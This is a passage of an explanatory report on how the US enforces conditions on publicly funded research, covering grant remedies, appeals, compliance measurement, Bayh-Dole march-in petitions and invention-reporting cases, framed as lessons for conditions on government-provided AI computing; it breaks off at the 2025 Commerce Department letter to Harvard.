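# How conditions on publicly funded research have been enforced, and what that suggests for state-provided computing power

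## What conditions on public research money are and how they can be enforced

Governments pay for much of the research done at universities, hospitals and institutes, and they rarely do so without conditions. A condition of award is a duty that a recipient accepts in exchange for public money or access to a public resource. In the United States, such conditions govern who owns the patent on a funded invention, when the public can read a paper for free, what a scientist may do with other people's genetic data, and which foreign nationals may work with sensitive technology. Some of these conditions have been in force for more than forty years, long enough to leave a record of who complied and what happened to those who did not. That record is useful now because governments have begun to provide computing power to AI developers and could attach conditions to it, such as safety testing, publication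 or security rules.

Conditions let a government create duties that general law does not. No general law obliges an American company to publish the experiments it pays for itself, but a funder can offer something of value to those who agree to publish, and whoever accepts is bound by that agreement. ACCESS, a program funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), gives researchers time on supercomputers for teaching and for open research intended for publication. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires every user to accept the terms on registering and again every 12 months. Users who break the terms may lose access, but only those who break a law also face being reported to the authorities. With a grant, taking the money can count as agreeing to the terms. The University of Iowa passed on to its researchers a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of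 medical research, under which a recipient agrees to the terms by drawing down the funds.

Congress's authority to attach conditions comes from the Spending Clause of the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration's Grant Terminations* (2026) lists four restrictions that the Supreme Court has placed on that authority. Recipients must have clear notice of a condition, and the condition must relate to the federal interest in the program, must not be coercive, and must not force recipients to violate another part of the Constitution, such as the protection of free speech. Lower courts have held that an agency may generally impose only conditions that Congress authorized by statute, though within those bounds it may write terms into an award that no statute spells out. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance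 for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks a program's statute above federal regulations, and both above the terms of the individual award.

People who design public computing programs look to research funding partly because the two already overlap. The lead investigator on an ACCESS project must ensure that no user is subject to a research-security prohibition from NSF or another federal agency. The *Appropriate Use Policy* of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a Department of Energy laboratory, extends the intellectual property terms of a federal grant to any computing that the grant pays for. Computing programs also select projects much as grant programs do. The NAIRR Pilot, the trial version of a National AI Research Resource, takes short proposals, sends each to at least two peer reviewers and then matches the winners to machines. Another reason is that public computing for AI is young,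 while research agencies have had decades to encounter recipients who break their terms. The cases will help show how far that experience applies to computing power.

### Four kinds of condition

The conditions in these cases differ in what the recipient owes, and they fall into four kinds:

- A duty to report: a university must tell the agency about each invention its researchers make with grant money.
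- A duty to share results: an author must place the accepted version of a paper in a public archive.
- A limit on use or on who may take part: a laboratory may analyze a genetic data set only for the project that the agency approved.
- A right reserved to the government: an agency may require the owner of a federally funded invention to license it to another firm (the march-in right, which no agency has used).

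Operators of public computers already attach several conditions of this sort. ACCESS users must keep to the goals of their approved project, report security breaches at once and acknowledge the machines in their papers, and they may not use the machines for financial gain. NSF NCAR's *NWSC End User Agreement*, which covers a supercomputing center in Wyoming, also forbids work unrelated to the approved purpose. NLR bars certain listed countries and companies they own or control. Empire AI, a consortium in New York State, makes the lead investigator responsible for every user's compliance and holds users to their institutions' standards of scientific integrity. NAISS's *General terms of use* let the operator of Sweden's national academic supercomputers log all usage to check that users observe the terms, and publish each user's name, project and consumption. Governments could add terms about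 the AI systems that users build, such as requiring safety tests before a developer releases a model. The ACCESS policy requires no such tests, and its only rule that mentions AI forbids uploading allocation proposals and their supporting documents to unapproved generative AI tools.

### What an agency can do about a breach

When a recipient breaks a condition, the agency's options come from government-wide grant rules that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes and most agencies have adopted. Section 200.339 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Remedies for noncompliance*, lists these options, which appear below in rough order of severity.

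| Remedy | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Specific conditions | Leaves the award running but adds duties, such as more detailed financial reports, closer monitoring, or payment only after the recipient has spent the money |
| Withheld payment | Holds back money until the recipient corrects the fault |
| Disallowed costs | Refuses to cover some or all of the activity in which the breach occurred |
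| Suspension | Halts the award for a time, in part or in whole |
| Termination | Ends the award, in part or in whole |
| Withheld further funds | Refuses the project new awards, or refuses a continuation award (the next yearly instalment of a grant that the agency has already approved for several years) |
| Debarment | Excludes the recipient from federal awards across the government |

Under Section 200.339, an agency must conclude that specific conditions cannot fix a breach before it turns to a harsher remedy. It may then choose any remedy, or several at once. The section does not require agencies to use these powers, so an agency that learns of a breach and ignores it has not broken this rule. According to *How long may my debarment last?*, CustomsMobile's copy of the relevant regulation, debarment should generally not exceed three years, though the official in charge may set a longer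 period.

NIH's stated practice is milder than the rules permit. Under its *Remedies for Noncompliance or Enforcement Actions*, NIH generally suspends a grant first so that the recipient can correct the problem, and terminates it immediately only when it must, for instance to protect public health. Under its *Specific Award Conditions and remedies for noncompliance*, the response depends on how severe the breach was and how long it lasted, and a recipient that is already correcting the problem may still face closer monitoring or a temporary bar on new awards. If NIH terminates a grant for a material breach, it must report the termination in SAM.gov, the federal database of contractors and grant recipients, where the entry stays for five years. During that time, any federal agency considering a new award above a set size must take the entry into account.

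Refusing a continuation award is less conspicuous than terminating a grant, since NIH only declines to pay the next instalment. The permitted reasons include poor progress, broken terms, and the catch-all reason that further funding would not be in the government's best interests.

Terminations are hard to interpret because agencies also end grants whose terms nobody has broken. The eCFR's *Termination* lists four grounds: the recipient failed to comply, both parties agreed to stop, the recipient wanted to stop, or the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". OMB added the priorities ground in 2020 and amended it in 2024. According to NIH's *Updated Terms and Conditions of Award*, every NIH award issued since October 1, 2025 includes it. Agencies have terminated billions of dollars' worth of grants since the start of President Trump's second term, and the Congressional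 Research Service found that they cited a mismatch with administration policy more often than a breach. Terminations for a policy mismatch are not evidence about compliance, and counting them as enforcement would badly inflate the total.

The priorities ground for ending an award may soon become broader. In *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), proposed on May 29, OMB argued that grant spending had outgrown the rules for overseeing it. Among many other changes, the proposal would let an agency terminate or suspend an award whenever the agency judged that to be in its own interest. Congress then barred OMB from finalizing the rule through December 11, 2026. AIBS, an association of biologists that opposes the change, urges members to press for a longer bar in *Action Alert: Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*.

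### Who decides, and what appeal exists

The agency that made the award is a party to the agreement, and it is also the first to decide whether the recipient broke the terms and how to respond. A university that passes part of its grant to another institution has most of the same powers over that institution, although it can only recommend debarment.

Under the eCFR's *Opportunities to object, hearings, and appeals*, an agency that starts any remedy must let the recipient object and submit information. It must offer a hearing or an appeal only where another statute or regulation requires one, and those requirements vary widely. Before cutting off money over race or sex discrimination, for example, an agency must give notice, seek voluntary compliance, offer a trial-like hearing, report to Congress and then wait 30 days. Few research conditions carry such extensive procedures.

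NIH grant recipients appeal first within the agency and then, according to NIH's *Grant Appeals Procedures*, to the Departmental Appeals Board of its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS). OpenGrants' *Grant appeal rights depend on one word* lists the four decisions they can appeal: termination for breach, a finding that the recipient misspent or could not account for money, refusal of a continuation award because of an earlier breach, and a determination that the grant is void. The recipient has 30 days to file. Termination because of agency priorities is not on the list so, oddly, a recipient accused of a breach can appeal while one that loses its grant through no fault of its own cannot. In *University of Cincinnati* (2025), NIH argued that the Board had no jurisdiction over a grant NIH had ended because of agency priorities, and the Board rejected the university's appeal.

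Recipients can also sue, but they must first determine which court can hear the case. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a federal district court set aside an agency action that is arbitrary or unlawful. The Tucker Act sends claims for money under a government contract to the Court of Federal Claims, which has no general power to issue injunctions. The choice of court therefore depends on whether a grant counts as a contract. In August 2025 the Supreme Court split over terminated NIH grants. Four justices favored the claims court for the whole dispute and four favored the district court. Justice Barrett's deciding vote allowed challenges to NIH's policy guidance to stay in the district court but sent demands to restore the grants to the claims court. Woolhandler (2026) objects that this undermined precedent and Congress's intent that district courts review grant disputes. Litigation continues,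 and Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court* reports that appeal judges seemed inclined in October 2026 to leave Harvard's case, over more than $2 billion in grants, with the district court.

On the substance, courts have limited agencies' power to change or end grants. In July 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts held that the administration could not use a change of policy to rewrite the terms of grants it had already awarded, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*. If that ruling lasts, it matters to any funder that hopes to add conditions after an award. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal over grants to University of California researchers that two agencies had ended on the grounds that they related to diversity programs. This leaves standing a lower court's ruling that the cuts likely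 violated the First Amendment, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026).

### Compliance and enforcement are different measurements

The compliance rate is the share of recipients, or of required acts, that meet a condition, whether or not anyone enforces it. Enforcement is what the funder does when someone breaks the condition, which can range from sending a reminder to withholding money, removing access or prosecuting. Either can be high while the other is low. Researchers may file every report out of habit, or because their university's grants office insists, and the agency then has nobody to punish. An agency may also punish every breach it hears about but hear about very few. The absence of penalties therefore doesn't show whether everyone complied or the agency neglected enforcement.

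A hypothetical example shows how badly audit results can be misread. A public computing center with 1,000 users audits 10 of them and finds 2 in breach. If the audits are accurate, the center knows only that 2 users failed and 8 passed, so the total in breach could be anywhere from 2 to 992. If it chose the 10 at random, the natural estimate is that 20% of all users, about 200 people, are in breach, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 56%. If it chose users it already suspected, the 20% can't be applied to everyone else. Reporting a compliance rate of 99.8% would be wrong in either case, because it would count the 990 unaudited users as compliant.

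A count of detected violations is a minimum for the number that occurred, because the funder may not learn of every breach. The count also depends on how hard the funder looks. If the center audited 100 users the next year and found 20 in breach, its count would rise tenfold without any change in conduct. Terminations in SAM.gov undercount breaches further, because an agency enters one only for a material breach, and only after the recipient has exhausted its objections or let 30 days pass without saying it will appeal. A breach that the agency resolved by requiring extra reports or delaying a payment produces no termination to record.

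An enforcement rate needs its own denominator, the number of violations. If the center suspends one of the two accounts it found breaking the rules, it has acted on half of the known violations but an unknown share of all violations. These measures don't suit reserved rights well, because the recipient has nothing to comply with until the agency invokes the right. For reserved rights, it is more informative to report how often someone asked the agency to act and how often it did.

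## March-in rights: a power that no agency has used

The march-in right is the best-known right that the US government reserves over research it funds. It is the power, under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, to make a patent owner share a funded invention. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Intellectual Property* (2026) that outsiders had asked agencies to march in about a dozen times since 1980 and that the agencies had refused every time. No agency had marched in on its own initiative either, although the Commerce Department raised the possibility in a 2025 letter to Harvard. Many officials still defend the right because they think the threat alone makes patent owners behave better.

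### What the recipient gets and what the government keeps

Before 1980, agencies often kept the patents on inventions they had paid for, and few companies used them. GAO's *Federal Research* (2009) describes 26 agency policies on who could use the results of funded research. *Patents, Products, and Public Health* (1999), an essay giving the personal views of two NIH officials, McGarey and Levey, reports that only 4% of more than 28,000 government-owned patents were licensed. The usual explanation is that the government rarely offered exclusive licenses, so a drug company could pay for clinical trials and then have a rival copy the drug.

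The Bayh-Dole Act lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses own inventions they conceive or first get working under a federal funding agreement. A 1983 presidential memorandum extended the policy to larger companies. Owners may license their patents exclusively and keep the royalties, but they must report each invention and try to bring it into use. They may give an exclusive license for the US market only to a company that agrees to manufacture substantially in the United States.

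The government keeps both a free license to use the invention for its own purposes and the march-in right. Under the U.S. Code's *March-in rights*, the agency that funded the work may require the owner or its exclusive licensee to license the invention to another applicant on reasonable terms. If they refuse, the agency may grant the license itself. The owner keeps the patent and can still enforce it against everyone else. The new licensee would presumably pay a royalty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2016).

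An agency may march in only if it determines that action is necessary on one of four grounds.

| Ground | What has gone wrong | Does the statute suspend the order during appeals? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-use | The owner has not taken effective steps toward "practical application" of the invention, or is not expected to within a reasonable time | Yes |
| Health or safety | The owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy a health or safety need | No |
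| Public use | The owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy a federal regulation that requires public use | Yes |
| Domestic manufacture | The owner did not obtain the required promise to manufacture in the United States, or the exclusive licensee is breaking it | No |

### From complaint to license

The procedure, which the Commerce Department last revised in March 2023, appears in the eCFR's *Exercise of march-in rights*. It has six steps:

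1. The agency writes to the funding recipient about the information it has received and asks for an informal consultation. If the recipient does not respond within 30 days, the agency may go ahead without it.
2. Within 120 days of the consultation, the agency either opens a proceeding or tells the recipient in writing that it will not pursue the matter.
3. To open a proceeding, the agency sends a notice that gives its reasons and names the uses of the invention for which it may require a license. The recipient and any exclusive licensee have 30 days to object.
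4. If they raise a genuine dispute about the facts, an official conducts fact-finding. They may bring lawyers, call witnesses and confront the agency's. The official sends written findings and a recommendation to the head of the agency, and both sides have 30 days to submit arguments.
5. The head of the agency, or a delegate, decides within 90 days of the end of the fact-finding or of any oral argument, whichever is later. If the deadline passes, the proceeding lapses and the agency can never march in on the same facts and reasons.
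6. Anyone whom the decision harms has 60 days to petition the Court of Federal Claims.

If both sides used the full time at each step, the fixed periods alone would add up to about 11 months. The fact-finding and the court case would add to that, and neither has a time limit. Under the statute, an order on health or safety grounds can take effect while the owner appeals, but the regulation suspends any decision unfavorable to the owner until the appeals end. The new licensee could therefore have to wait while the owner took its case as far as the Supreme Court.

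In the four cases that GAO reviewed in 2009, agencies took 5 to 30 months just to decide against opening a march-in proceeding. Patents last about 20 years from the date of application, and NIH officials told GAO that a drug may take up to 14 years to reach the market. When a petitioner objects to how a company sells a drug, the patent may therefore have only about six years left, unless the owner has obtained an extension.

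In an emergency, the government can act faster under a separate law, section 1498 of title 28, which lets it use any patented invention immediately, whoever funded the research. The owner can then sue for compensation. McGarey and Levey thought this the logical choice in a true public health emergency because legal disputes under the march-in procedure would keep the public waiting. But section 1498 covers only use by or for the government. It would let an agency buy a generic drug for its own programs, whereas a march-in could let a competitor sell the drug to everyone.

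### The petitions

Nobody keeps an official list of petitions, so counts differ. In 2009 GAO wrote that the Department of Energy (DOE) had never received one, but in 2026 GAO included DOE among the agencies that had. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an advocacy group that filed some of the petitions, maintains the fullest list, *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights*.

The small number of petitions is not evidence that patent owners rarely give grounds for one. Officials at the four agencies GAO examined in 2009 said they made no ongoing effort to look for cases and relied on competitors, interest groups and the press to report them. NIH alone made 50,980 awards in fiscal year 2008. Recipients also did not have to tell agencies how much progress their licensees had made toward a product.

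#### CellPro, 1997

CellPro, a small biotechnology company in Washington State, sold a device that separated stem cells from a patient's bone marrow so that doctors could return them after cancer treatment. A researcher at Johns Hopkins University had invented the underlying technology with an NIH grant, and Baxter Healthcare held rights to it under the university's patents. CellPro turned down license terms that two other companies had accepted, and then lost a patent suit. In March 1997 its lawyers, including former Senator Birch Bayh, after whom the Act is named, asked HHS to march in. They argued that Hopkins and Baxter had been too slow to develop the invention, and that patients needed CellPro's device because it was the only one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved.

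NIH refused CellPro's petition on August 1, 1997. It found no failure to develop the invention, since Baxter was selling its own device in Europe and American researchers were using it widely in clinical trials. On the health ground, NIH accepted that the need existed but concluded that it was reasonably satisfied. It relied on a court order, issued days earlier, that let CellPro keep selling its device until three months after the FDA approved an alternative. Baxter had also pledged to give patients more access to its device if CellPro cut back its support for clinical research. NIH's *Determination in the Case of Petition of CellPro, Inc* did not rule out a later march-in. It said that one was not warranted "at this time", and NIH kept jurisdiction until a comparable product went on sale.

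CellPro never got its license. In September 1998 it withdrew the petition and agreed to pay Hopkins and Baxter $15.6 million, and it filed for bankruptcy soon afterwards. Patients kept access to the device during the dispute, but it is less clear what they lost later. Nexell, which had taken over Baxter's product, also bought the rights to CellPro's. KEI writes that this ended CellPro's device, which some cancer doctors preferred. McGarey and Levey thought the market had solved the problem, though they conceded that Nexell might develop only the more promising of the two devices. NIH had found in 1997 that it was too early to claim that either device benefited patients, so the loss may have been small.

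#### Norvir, 2004 and 2012

Abbott Laboratories owned the patents on Norvir, an HIV drug developed partly with NIH money. According to KEI, Abbott raised the price by 400% in December 2003. Essential Inventions petitioned NIH the following month, arguing that the price endangered patients' health by putting the drug out of reach for many of them. NIH held a public hearing, the only one in any march-in case on KEI's list, and refused the petition in July 2004. It found that Abbott had made the drug sufficiently available, called march-in an inappropriate way to control prices, and left drug prices to Congress. It suggested that the Federal Trade Commission take up the complaint that Abbott was stifling competition.

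On the same day as the Norvir petition, Essential Inventions filed another over Xalatan, a glaucoma drug that Pfizer sold in the United States for two to five times its price in other rich countries. NIH refused that too, saying patients could readily get the drug. A second Norvir petition, in 2012, asked NIH to march in whenever Americans paid more than patients in other high-income countries. NIH answered that such a price gap met none of the four statutory grounds.

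#### Fabrazyme, 2010

In August 2010, three people petitioned HHS to open the patent on Fabrazyme to other manufacturers. The drug was the only approved treatment in the United States for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder. Genzyme, which held an exclusive license to the patent from the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, could not make enough of it. This looked like a clear case of a licensee failing to meet a health need. NIH refused the petition in December because Genzyme was working diligently on the problem and no other company was likely to win FDA approval before Genzyme solved it. By that reasoning, march-in rights are of little use in a drug shortage unless a second manufacturer already has an approved product.

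#### Xtandi, 2016 to 2023

Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug, came out of University of California research funded by HHS and the Defense Department. The licensee, the Japanese company Astellas, was charging Americans about $129,000 a year when KEI and a patient group petitioned both departments in January 2016. Twelve members of Congress noted that the drug cost $39,000 in Japan and Sweden and $30,000 in Canada. A generic manufacturer, Biolyse, offered to supply federal programs for $3 a pill, about 95% less than Medicare was paying. NIH refused the petition that June because sales were rising and there was no sign of a shortage. The petitioners appealed to the Secretary of HHS, but Francis Collins, the NIH director who had made the first decision, rejected the appeal in 2017.

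Further petitions followed in 2019 and 2021. In March 2023 HHS rejected the last of these, again because the drug was widely available. It added that marching in would not be an effective way to lower the price, given the likely length of the proceedings and the little time left on the patents, which were due to expire between May 2026 and August 2027. The patents had more than ten years left when the first petition arrived, so the delay had helped create one of the grounds for refusal.

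### Does a high price count?

In the pricing cases, NIH asked whether patients could obtain the drug and gave little weight to what they paid. Whether the law permits that approach depends on the meaning of "reasonable terms". The non-use ground applies when an owner has failed to achieve "practical application", which the Act defines to include making the invention's benefits "available to the public on reasonable terms". If price is one of those terms, a company that sells a drug at an unreasonable price has not achieved practical application, even if the drug is widely available.

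Peter Arno and Michael Davis argued in a 2001 law review article, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes, that the Act had always contained a powerful price-control clause and that agencies had never enforced it. After the two repeated the argument in the *Washington Post* in 2002, Bayh and his co-sponsor Robert Dole replied there that they had never intended the government to set prices. The Act doesn't mention a reasonable price, they wrote, and an agency can step in only when the company has failed to turn the invention into a product.

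Both readings have weaknesses. The senators' account is narrower than their own statute, which also lets an agency act on a health need after the product has reached the market, and it makes the words "on reasonable terms" nearly redundant. Their recollection 22 years later is also weaker evidence of what Congress meant than the text it passed. The opposing reading is weakened by the lack of any test for a reasonable price in the Act, which a Congress that wanted to control prices would probably have included. NIH had also dropped a pricing clause of its own in 1995. Bayh's later work gives some reason to question his testimony but doesn't refute it. He represented CellPro in 1997, but CellPro had not based its case on price. He spoke for Abbott at the 2004 hearing while working for a law firm that represented the company. No court has settled the question, because no agency has marched in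 and given an owner a decision to appeal.

The executive branch has favored each side in turn. In January 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Act's regulations, proposed to rule out march-in based on price alone. President Biden then directed it to consider dropping that provision, and the final rule of March 2023 omitted it. In December 2023 NIST published draft guidance that would let agencies consider price as one factor among several, under both the non-use ground and the health or safety ground. For instance, an agency might ask whether a company had suddenly and steeply raised its price during a disaster.

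The draft was cautious, despite the alarm it caused. It would not have bound any agency and did not define an unreasonable price. Two of its eight hypothetical cases discussed price, one about water purification and the other about respiratory masks, but none of its three drug examples did.

NIST received 51,762 comments that took a side, and 91% of them supported the draft. That figure is weak evidence of public opinion, because GAO found that 98% of the comments copied one of nine templates and that a single template accounted for 82% of the total. Among the 1,022 original comments, 656 supported the draft and 366 opposed it. All 52 universities that commented were opposed, and many warned that companies would stop licensing university inventions if an agency might later object to their prices.

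There is little evidence for or against that warning. Two biotechnology executives told GAO in 2009 that investors worried far more about whether a product would work and how soon it would sell than about march-in. DOE officials recalled that 60 small businesses had called with questions about march-in after one funding announcement, and that the vast majority applied anyway. But no agency had ever used the right, and these companies might react quite differently if one used it over price.

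Revisions to the draft continued until August 2024 and then stalled. In December 2025, NIST officials told GAO that they had no timeline for finishing it. They cited a lack of consensus among agencies and stakeholders, and the new administration's changing priorities. The debate over the Act has continued on other issues. *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (Allen 2026) attacked suggestions that the government should manage the research it funds like a venture capital fund.

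### Which products the right can reach

Even an agency that wanted to march in over price could do so for few drugs. The right covers only subject inventions, while a typical product is covered by several patents with different origins. NIH officials described to GAO a genetic test that used 17 patents from 13 organizations, only some of which had received government money. If an agency forced a license on one patent, the owner of another could still block the competitor.

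In *Using Bayh-Dole Act March-In Rights to Lower US Drug Prices*, Ouellette and Sampat (2024) examined 883 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1985 to 2022. Of these, 68 had at least one patent that disclosed federal funding, but only 18, or 2% of the total, had no other patents. For the other 50, a generic competitor would also need rights to patents that a march-in doesn't cover. Xtandi is among the 18, so the petitioners had chosen one of the few drugs for which a march-in might have worked. The study left out biologic drugs, which are often the most expensive. Ouellette and Sampat suspect that the share would be even smaller for biologics, because they tend to have more patents.

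The agency must also show that it provided funding of a kind the Act covers, that the work under that funding is linked to the invention, and that the invention meets the legal definition. Patents are supposed to disclose federal support, but GAO found that some omit it or name the wrong award. Other patents disclose federal support but fall outside the Act, for example because the grant was mainly for education. The agency may then have to search old publications and check which inventors worked under which grant. GAO counted 129,643 US patents with application dates from 2000 to 2024 that disclose federal support, and it considers that number an underestimate.

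### Does the threat work without use?

March-in might still be worth having if patent owners fear it enough to change their conduct. McGarey and Levey thought this deterrent effect was its greatest value. They argued that a company that licenses a patent only to keep it from competitors knows it could lose its exclusive rights. Several stakeholders told GAO much the same for its 2026 report. In 2009, officials at the Defense Department, NASA and NIH said that the right gave them leverage, and one NIH official said that the agency's involvement alone was often enough to get a problem solved. DOE officials disagreed, saying that their contractors already wanted to sell what they invented and that no agency had ever carried out the threat. Nobody could give GAO any data on how often the possibility of a march-in came up in negotiations or changed the outcome.

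PORTAL, a research program on drug regulation and law, suggests in slides that march-in rights "may actually be working", since no product in the cases it considered had been shelved. The slides cite *Do March-In Rights Ensure Access to Medical Products* (Treasure, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2015), which drew on past petition hearings and 12 interviews. But companies also rarely shelve these inventions because universities commonly write deadlines into their licenses and can end the license of a company that misses them. One university official told GAO that the university rarely had to remind licensees of their deadlines. These contracts would keep companies developing products even if Congress repealed the march-in right.

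Cases in which an owner gave something up are better evidence, and the clearest is Norvir. According to KEI, Abbott responded to the 2004 petition by offering to reverse its price increase for federal programs, which then covered roughly 70% of patients on HIV drugs. The concession was substantial and came while the petition was pending. But it is hard to credit the march-in right alone, because members of Congress had joined the campaign and Abbott faced a public hearing. Abbott may have feared publicity or a new law more than it feared NIH.

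KEI reports that after NIH refused the Fabrazyme petition, the agency kept monitoring the shortage and forced Mount Sinai to stop enforcing a court order against a competing drug in Europe. If so, the petition helped patients in Europe, but the Americans who were short of Fabrazyme still had only one supplier.

Other examples have weaker evidence. Defense officials told GAO about a patent dispute in the early 1990s in which one contractor talked of petitioning for a march-in. The department held informal discussions with both companies and withdrew, and the companies then settled. KEI also credits the threat of march-in with opening up the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation's stem cell patents to researchers in 2001. It says that the Centers for Disease Control made a similar threat in 2006 over patents needed for bird flu vaccines, but does not report the outcome. KEI campaigns for wider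 use of the right, so its account of why a patent owner gave way deserves some caution.

Its account of CellPro shows why. KEI credits NIH with keeping the company's device on the market, but a federal court's order allowed the sales to continue, and McGarey and Levey called its timing pure luck. Baxter's pledge to widen access is easier to connect to the petition, because Baxter made it in a letter to the Secretary of HHS while NIH was deciding.

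A dispute over genetic tests suggests that the length of march-in proceedings can also give a company leverage. KEI reports that Ventana Medical Systems asked DOE in 1999 to use the government's rights in a University of California patent, and that Ventana obtained a license after 30 months of fact-finding. In what appears to be the same dispute, GAO found that DOE had decided against a march-in because the existing license was fair and the complaining company had not proved its case. If so, Ventana obtained its license even though DOE rejected its request. A patent owner may settle to escape years of proceedings, even if the agency is unlikely ever to march in.

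These cases make it plausible that a petition, or a call from the agency, sometimes leads an owner already under public pressure to make a limited concession. They don't show that march-in rights restrain prices in general, and the Xtandi case suggests that they do not. Seven years of petitions produced no march-in, and according to GAO the drug could cost an uninsured patient as much as $178,000 a year, compared with the average wholesale price of about $129,000 that the petitioners cited in 2016. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but neither suggests that Astellas made a concession. By 2023 it had little reason to make one, because NIH had rejected every petition about price since 2004.

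## Invention reporting, loss of title and the 2025 action against Harvard

An agency can march in on an invention only if it knows that the invention exists and that the agency's money paid for it. The Bayh-Dole Act therefore requires recipients to report their inventions, and it lets the government take ownership of any reported late or never. The government has used this penalty, unlike the march-in right. The Army took a patent from a small maker of gas masks, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2004. In August 2025 the Commerce Department threatened to use both powers against Harvard University.

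### What recipients must report

Most of the duties appear in a standard patent rights clause that agencies write into their funding agreements. A recipient must have its technical staff agree in writing to disclose their inventions promptly to the people who handle its patents, according to *37 CFR Sec. 401.14 Standard patent rights clauses*, a copy of the clause from NIFA, an Agriculture Department agency that funds research. After an inventor discloses an invention to them, the recipient has two months to tell the funding agency. According to the eCFR, the report must identify the inventors and the funding agreement and give enough technical detail for the agency to understand how the invention works. The recipient then decides whether to own the invention, which the clause calls electing title.

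A notice in the Federal Register (2018) summarizes the deadlines for disclosure and election. The table adds the other duties.

| Duty | Deadline | Can the agency take title for a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the invention to the agency | Two months after the inventor's written report | Yes |
| Elect title | Two years after disclosure to the agency, or sooner if a publication or sale has limited the time left to seek a patent | Yes |
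| Apply for a patent | Normally one year after electing title, and ten months after that first application for other countries | Yes, in any country where the recipient did not apply in time |
| State the federal support in the patent | In both the application and the issued patent | No |
| Report on how the invention is being used | When the agency asks, at most once a year | No |
| Manufacture substantially in the United States | For as long as a company holds an exclusive license to use or sell the invention there, unless the agency waives the duty | No, but the agency may march in |

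A recipient that misses a deadline loses title only if the agency asks for it in writing, and the agency can extend the deadlines. A recipient that loses title because it did not elect it normally keeps a free license to use the invention, but one that missed the disclosure deadline does not.

The system depends heavily on individual scientists, because the two-month period starts only when an inventor writes to the patent staff. A university can pass on every report within two months while the agency remains unaware of inventions that nobody in the laboratory wrote up.

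### How much goes unreported

Auditors have been finding faulty invention reports for decades. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (1999), which drew on a review of more than 2,000 patents issued in 1997 and a draft inspector-general report about NIH, found that recipients were not complying with the rules on disclosing and reporting inventions. The government's records of its own licenses were inaccurate, incomplete and inconsistent, and some inventions were missing altogether, so agencies did not always know which inventions they could use for free. Arti Rai and Bhaven Sampat's *Accountability in Patenting of Federally Funded Research* (2012) also treated poor reporting as an obstacle to holding funded institutions to the Act's terms.

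The share of inventions that recipients fail to report is much harder to determine. In 2020 KEI, the advocacy group behind several march-in petitions, examined 126 patents belonging to the vaccine maker Moderna. None included a statement disclosing federal support, although DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had funded some of the company's work. But a patent needs such a statement only if the invention came out of the funded work, and Moderna also did a great deal of research with private money. KEI therefore could not show how many of the 126 patents should have included one.

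Some of these failures are also easier to detect than others. By comparing patents with its own invention reports, an agency can find inventions that were patented with a mention of a federal grant but never reported, and those that were reported but patented without the statement. The comparison misses inventions for which the university did neither, and the government is least likely to learn about those. Lateness is harder still to detect, because the agency needs the date on which the inventor first wrote to the patent staff, which is in the university's files. Counts of faulty reports are therefore minimums, and an agency that wants a better figure has to ask recipients for their internal records.

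### The company that lost its patent

In 1992 Campbell Plastics, a small company, agreed to develop parts of a protective mask for Army aircrew. Its contract required it to report inventions on a particular Defense Department form, but the forms it submitted listed none. In 1997 the company applied for a patent on a gas mask with sonically welded seams. It told the Army about the patent only after it was issued in April 1999. The contracting officer decided that the company had forfeited title to the invention, and the board that hears military contract disputes agreed.

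Campbell argued that the Army already knew about the invention from progress reports and drawings the company had sent over the years, and that forfeiture was too harsh when the government had suffered no harm. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, rejected both arguments in *Campbell Plastics v. Brownlee* (2004). The contract required a single, easily identified disclosure, and the court held that scattered technical details did not meet that requirement. The Army did not have to prove harm, because the contract let it take title for the failure to disclose alone. The patent acknowledged the government's license to use the invention, but that did not make up for the missing disclosure.

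This was a severe result for a paperwork failure, and it removed any doubt that the penalty is enforceable. But it is little evidence of how often agencies impose the penalty, because there is no judgment when a recipient signs over a patent without going to court or an agency forgives a late report. Campbell was also a small contractor with one invention in dispute. Taking title from a large university might put at risk licenses, start-up companies and a research relationship that the agency wanted to keep.

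### The end of the 60-day limit

For many years, the standard clause let an agency request title only within 60 days of learning that the recipient had missed the deadline for disclosing the invention or electing title. If the agency did not request title in that time, the recipient kept the invention. NIST removed this limit in a rule it issued in 2018. According to NIST, the rule's changes affect new funding agreements executed after May 14, 2018.

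A reasonable argument for the change is that large agencies receive many invention reports, and an official may not notice a missed deadline and decide what to do about it within two months. But recipients now risk losing title for much longer. Under the new clause, an agency could learn in 2026 that a university had disclosed an invention three weeks late, do nothing, and ask for the patent in 2036, after a licensee had spent heavily on clinical trials. A careful investor would want to see the university's reporting records before buying a license, and might also want written assurance from the agency.

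The date of the funding agreement therefore matters greatly in any dispute over title. If a university disclosed an invention late under an unamended 2010 agreement, the agency learned of the failure when the report arrived, and its right to request title expired 60 days later. If the university never disclosed the invention, the 60 days may not have started.

### The Commerce Department's letter

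On August 8, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard's president, Alan Garber, and published the letter on X. According to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents*, he alleged that Harvard was in breach because it had been late to disclose inventions and elect title, had not followed the preference for American manufacturing, and had not taken effective steps to bring inventions into use. He announced an "immediate comprehensive review" of Harvard's compliance.

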